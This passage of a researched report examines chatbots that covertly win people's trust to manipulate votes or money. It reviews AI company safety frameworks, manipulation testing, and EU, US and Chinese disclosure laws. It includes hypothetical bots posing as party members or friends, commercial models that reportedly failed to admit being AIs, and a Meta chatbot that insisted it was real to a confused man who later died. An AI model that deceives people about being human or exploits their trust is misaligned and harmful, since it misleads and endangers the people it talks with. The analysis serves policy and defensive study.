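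The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion among the lesser risks it continues to research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, suggesting to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could therefore cause severe harm. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions", so it could include a long relationship.

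The two companies' positions are closer than these decisions suggest. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does list harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It was written to meet legal requirements in Europe and California.

| Document | How it treats manipulation | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Excludes it | None required for persuasion |
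| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Lists it as a systemic risk but sets no capability levels | OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Sets one critical level, which Google calls exploratory | Google assesses new frontier models, and one that reaches the level needs a documented safety case |

OpenAI's policy may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it classified a new model's hacking abilities.

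Google DeepMind (2026) has outlined how it tests for manipulation. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person either to a comparison group without AI or to a model steered, explicitly or less directly, towards manipulation. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, check whether behaviour has changed and debrief everyone. They assess how well the manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. Measuring behaviour is a strength, since changes of opinion have been a poor guide to action in other experiments. But a test that measures people only before and after a short session could miss a model that needs five weeks to win someone's trust.

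Testing before release is most useful for catching a new model that is far more manipulative than its predecessors. Dee doesn't require such a model. The model that won people's trust in the WhatsApp experiment was probably well below the threshold Google sets for severe harm. For chatphishing with current models, OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring after release makes more sense, if the company looks for patterns across an operator's accounts and conversations. An account that runs 4,000 friendships is much easier to recognise as an operation than any single one of those friendships.

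## Laws on disclosure and manipulation

An operator can avoid an AI company's rules by switching to another model, but the law applies whichever model the operator uses. Since 2018, several governments have required some chatbots to disclose that they are software, and the European Union also bans some kinds of manipulation.

Suppose a foreign operator runs a chatbot called Sam, which joins a political party's online group and poses as a member. For three months, Sam chats most evenings with Elena, a real member. A week before the election, Sam tells her that the party has betrayed people like them and that the best way to teach it a lesson is to stay at home. Sam's operator would probably be breaking several of these laws but would be hard to punish under any of them.

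### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. European Commission guidelines list four conditions, all of which a regulator has to establish for the ban on manipulation to apply.

First, someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. Sam's operator uses one, and the Act also covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU receive the system's output. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The guidelines' example of deception is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. Sam doesn't imitate a particular person, but the operator uses false information, Sam's party membership, to influence Elena.

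The third condition is that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, so the operator could argue that Sam only offered an opinion. But Elena gave that opinion extra weight because she thought it came from a disappointed fellow member, and no such member existed. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that she stayed at home because of Sam, only that the deception was likely to have such an effect.

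The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet in this case. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and Elena may have suffered none of these. The guidelines also let regulators consider wider harm to society and the number of people affected, but still require a significant effect on individuals. A regulator would therefore have to argue that losing a vote through deception is a significant harm in itself. Romance-baiting fits the ban much better, because its victims lose their savings.

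The harm requirement is harder to apply to companion chatbots. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the requirement often excludes psychological harm. The European Commission includes psychological harm in its guidelines, which describe a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, but it concedes that such harm is difficult to measure.

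### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the Act is easier to apply because it doesn't require harm. Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a notice buried in the terms and conditions doesn't meet the disclosure duty, and neither does a vague word such as "assistant". Providers can leave out the notice only if an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. Companion chatbots will probably need to give periodic reminders, and any chatbot must disclose what it is when someone asks. The guidelines also cover social media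 bots, and they require an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, to disclose whom it is acting for as well. Sam might therefore have to tell Elena in its first message that it is software, and name the operator.

These guidelines aren't binding. The Commission approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

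The disclosure duty doesn't cover messages that a person properly reviews and sends as the main participant in the conversation. This exempts a scam worker who uses ChatGPT to polish replies, but not an operator who lets software run most of the chat. If Sam's operator used another company's finished chatbot, that company, as the provider, would have the duty to disclose. The operator would still have to label deepfakes and some text published to inform the public, but the text rule wouldn't cover Sam's private messages to Elena. The ban on manipulation would still apply to the operator, since it covers people who use a system as well as those who supply it.

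The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so researchers running an experiment like the week-long WhatsApp test would probably not have to disclose the chatbot. It also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. A foreign intelligence service might claim this exclusion for Sam, though a European court would have good reason to reject the claim.

### What applies in December 2026

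The Digital Omnibus, a regulation published in July 2026, changed parts of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change in the Act's text and shows none to the ban on manipulation. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

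| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already in use | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
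| Rules for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A political consultancy with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for failing to disclose its chatbot, and it might treat the fine as a campaign cost.

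The high-risk rules will address the test case more directly. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover chatbots that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy, as well as systems intended to affect turnout, whoever uses them and whether or not they succeed. A provider will have to assess such a system's risks before it reaches the European market. An open campaign can do this, but Sam's operator would be very unlikely to submit paperwork for a covert operation. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) also warned that intent is hard to prove when a system has several possible uses.

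National authorities and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the new disclosure rules in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine for a chatbot posing as a human.

### California and New York

Three American state laws take different approaches to disclosure.

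| Law | In force since | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law of 2018 | July 2019 | Not to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a sale or a vote | None in the law itself |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | To tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
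| New York's companion law | November 2025 | To tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day, if the state's attorney general sues |

California's 2018 law was written with cases like Sam in mind, but it requires proof of several intentions. The operator must intend to mislead Elena about Sam's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive her about the content of the messages, with the aim of influencing a sale or a vote. If everything Sam wrote about the party was true, the operator could argue that the content wasn't deceptive. California could reply that the content included the phrase "people like us", which was false. Urging someone not to vote probably counts as influencing a vote, although the law doesn't mention turnout.

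The law would cover Dee's recommendation of a council candidate to Marta, since that is an attempt to influence a vote, but not the request for a donation to the legal fund, since a donation isn't a purchase of goods or services.

Under the 2018 law, an operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to use its general law on unfair business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A foreign political operation might not count as a business. No penalty under the 2018 law appears to have been publicly reported.

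The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion apps to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

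Sam fits SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot well because it gives human-like responses, can meet social needs and sustains a relationship. But the law's duties fall on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available, and Sam uses someone else's social network. Elena would also have to show that she was injured and find out whom to sue.

New York's law may be the easiest of the three to apply to Sam. It covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, all of which Sam does. Whoever operates or provides the companion is responsible for the notice, and the state doesn't have to prove any intent to deceive or any harm to Elena. At $15,000 a day, 90 days without a notice could cost the operator $1.35 million. A court might still decide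 that legislators meant the law only for companion apps.

One death shows why it matters whose understanding a disclosure law is based on. *Stealing Hearts & Data* (2026), a law review article, describes a retired man who had suffered from confusion since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him that it was real and invited him to its apartment. He fell on the way and died three days later. SB 243 requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, and Meta could have argued that this condition was not met. The European guidelines set a lower standard of alertness for an audience that includes elderly or disabled people, and would require the chatbot to correct someone who seemed confused.

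### China's rules

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) reports that they set limits on how models behave and make providers liable for violations. Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they must repeat both steps when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A December 2025 draft of the rules proposed that providers tell users they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and not use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions.

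Like SB 243, these rules are designed for companies that openly offer a service. They give a regulator information about such a company before its chatbot has many users, which the American laws don't do. But Sam's operator would not file a safety report, and Sam could befriend thousands of people while staying below both thresholds.

### Why disclosure mostly binds honest companies

A company that sells a companion app has a public identity and assets, so a regulator can contact it, inspect its product and fine it. Sam's operator has hidden its identity and may have no property in the country where Elena lives. Investigators would have to discover that Sam is software, trace it to the operator and then obtain the instructions that reveal Sam's aim, and the election would probably be over before they finished.

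Disclosure would also affect the two operators very differently. An honest campaign might lose little, since people in the experiments changed their views even when they knew they were talking to an AI. But Elena listens to Sam because it claims to be a fellow member, and it would lose that claim if it had to disclose that it was an AI.

The duty could still make covert operations harder indirectly, if AI companies trained their models to admit to being AIs whenever someone asked. An operator using those models would have trouble stopping them from admitting it. Article 50 doesn't require this training of a company that supplies only the underlying model, though the Commission encourages it. The commercial models tested with the WhatsApp persona often failed to admit that they were AIs, so such training could help. But an operator could instead retrain an open-source model to lie.

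The laws also give prosecutors and platforms a simpler accusation to make, because showing that Sam claimed to be human is easier than showing that it changed Elena's vote. This helps only after someone has exposed the operation.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the main objection to these laws is that they restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. People write the instructions for bots, so requiring a bot to say something also requires its author to say it. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because unpopular speakers may need anonymity to avoid retaliation. In 2012 it ruled that the government can't punish a statement merely for being false.

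The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in 2019 that officials enforcing a bot law may have to find out whether an anonymous account belongs to a person. Its owner might then have to give up their anonymity to prove they are human, and opponents could file false reports to force them to do so. Requiring proof of personhood for every account would put this burden on everyone.

Labelling a bot as software reveals much less than naming its operator, so an anonymous critic can run a labelled bot and remain anonymous. The label doesn't stop the bot from making any argument, and it tells listeners something they would want to know before trusting the bot. Fraud has never had full constitutional protection, and a bot that poses as a friend and asks for money is close to ordinary fraud.

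A foreign operator like Sam's has an even weaker claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Elena has rights as a listener. In 1965 the Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Requiring a label is easier to defend than banning foreign bots, because a label still lets Elena read what Sam writes.

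The reply is convincing for labels but doesn't fully answer the concern about enforcement. A state could reduce that problem by requiring strong evidence of automation before it asks an account's owner for anything. California's 2018 law also limits the threat to free speech by covering only deliberate deception about a sale or a vote, but this narrow scope makes it hard to use against Sam. A broader law would catch more covert bots but put more anonymous people at risk of having to identify themselves.

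### The sale of Character.AI

A chatbot that meets every disclosure requirement can still end up with an owner its users never chose. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. People often use the service for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

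The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's sale of user data, arguing that the company had promised users never to sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors. Only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, and it had been set up a day before the company picked it. Officials said that some of the conversations with children were sexually explicit (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said the company was offering the data without meaningful safeguards and urged the court to change the terms of the auction (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

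The company scheduled the auction for 1 December. In 2025 it had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella reports, but its archive still held chats from minors.

Whoever buys such a service and its archive also gets the characters that users already trust. Kokotajlo imagined this kind of takeover in 2020. A new owner could search the archive for people who had mentioned an inheritance or doubts about their party, and have a familiar character raise the subject. A notice that the character is an AI would still be accurate, but users would not learn from it that someone else now controlled the character.
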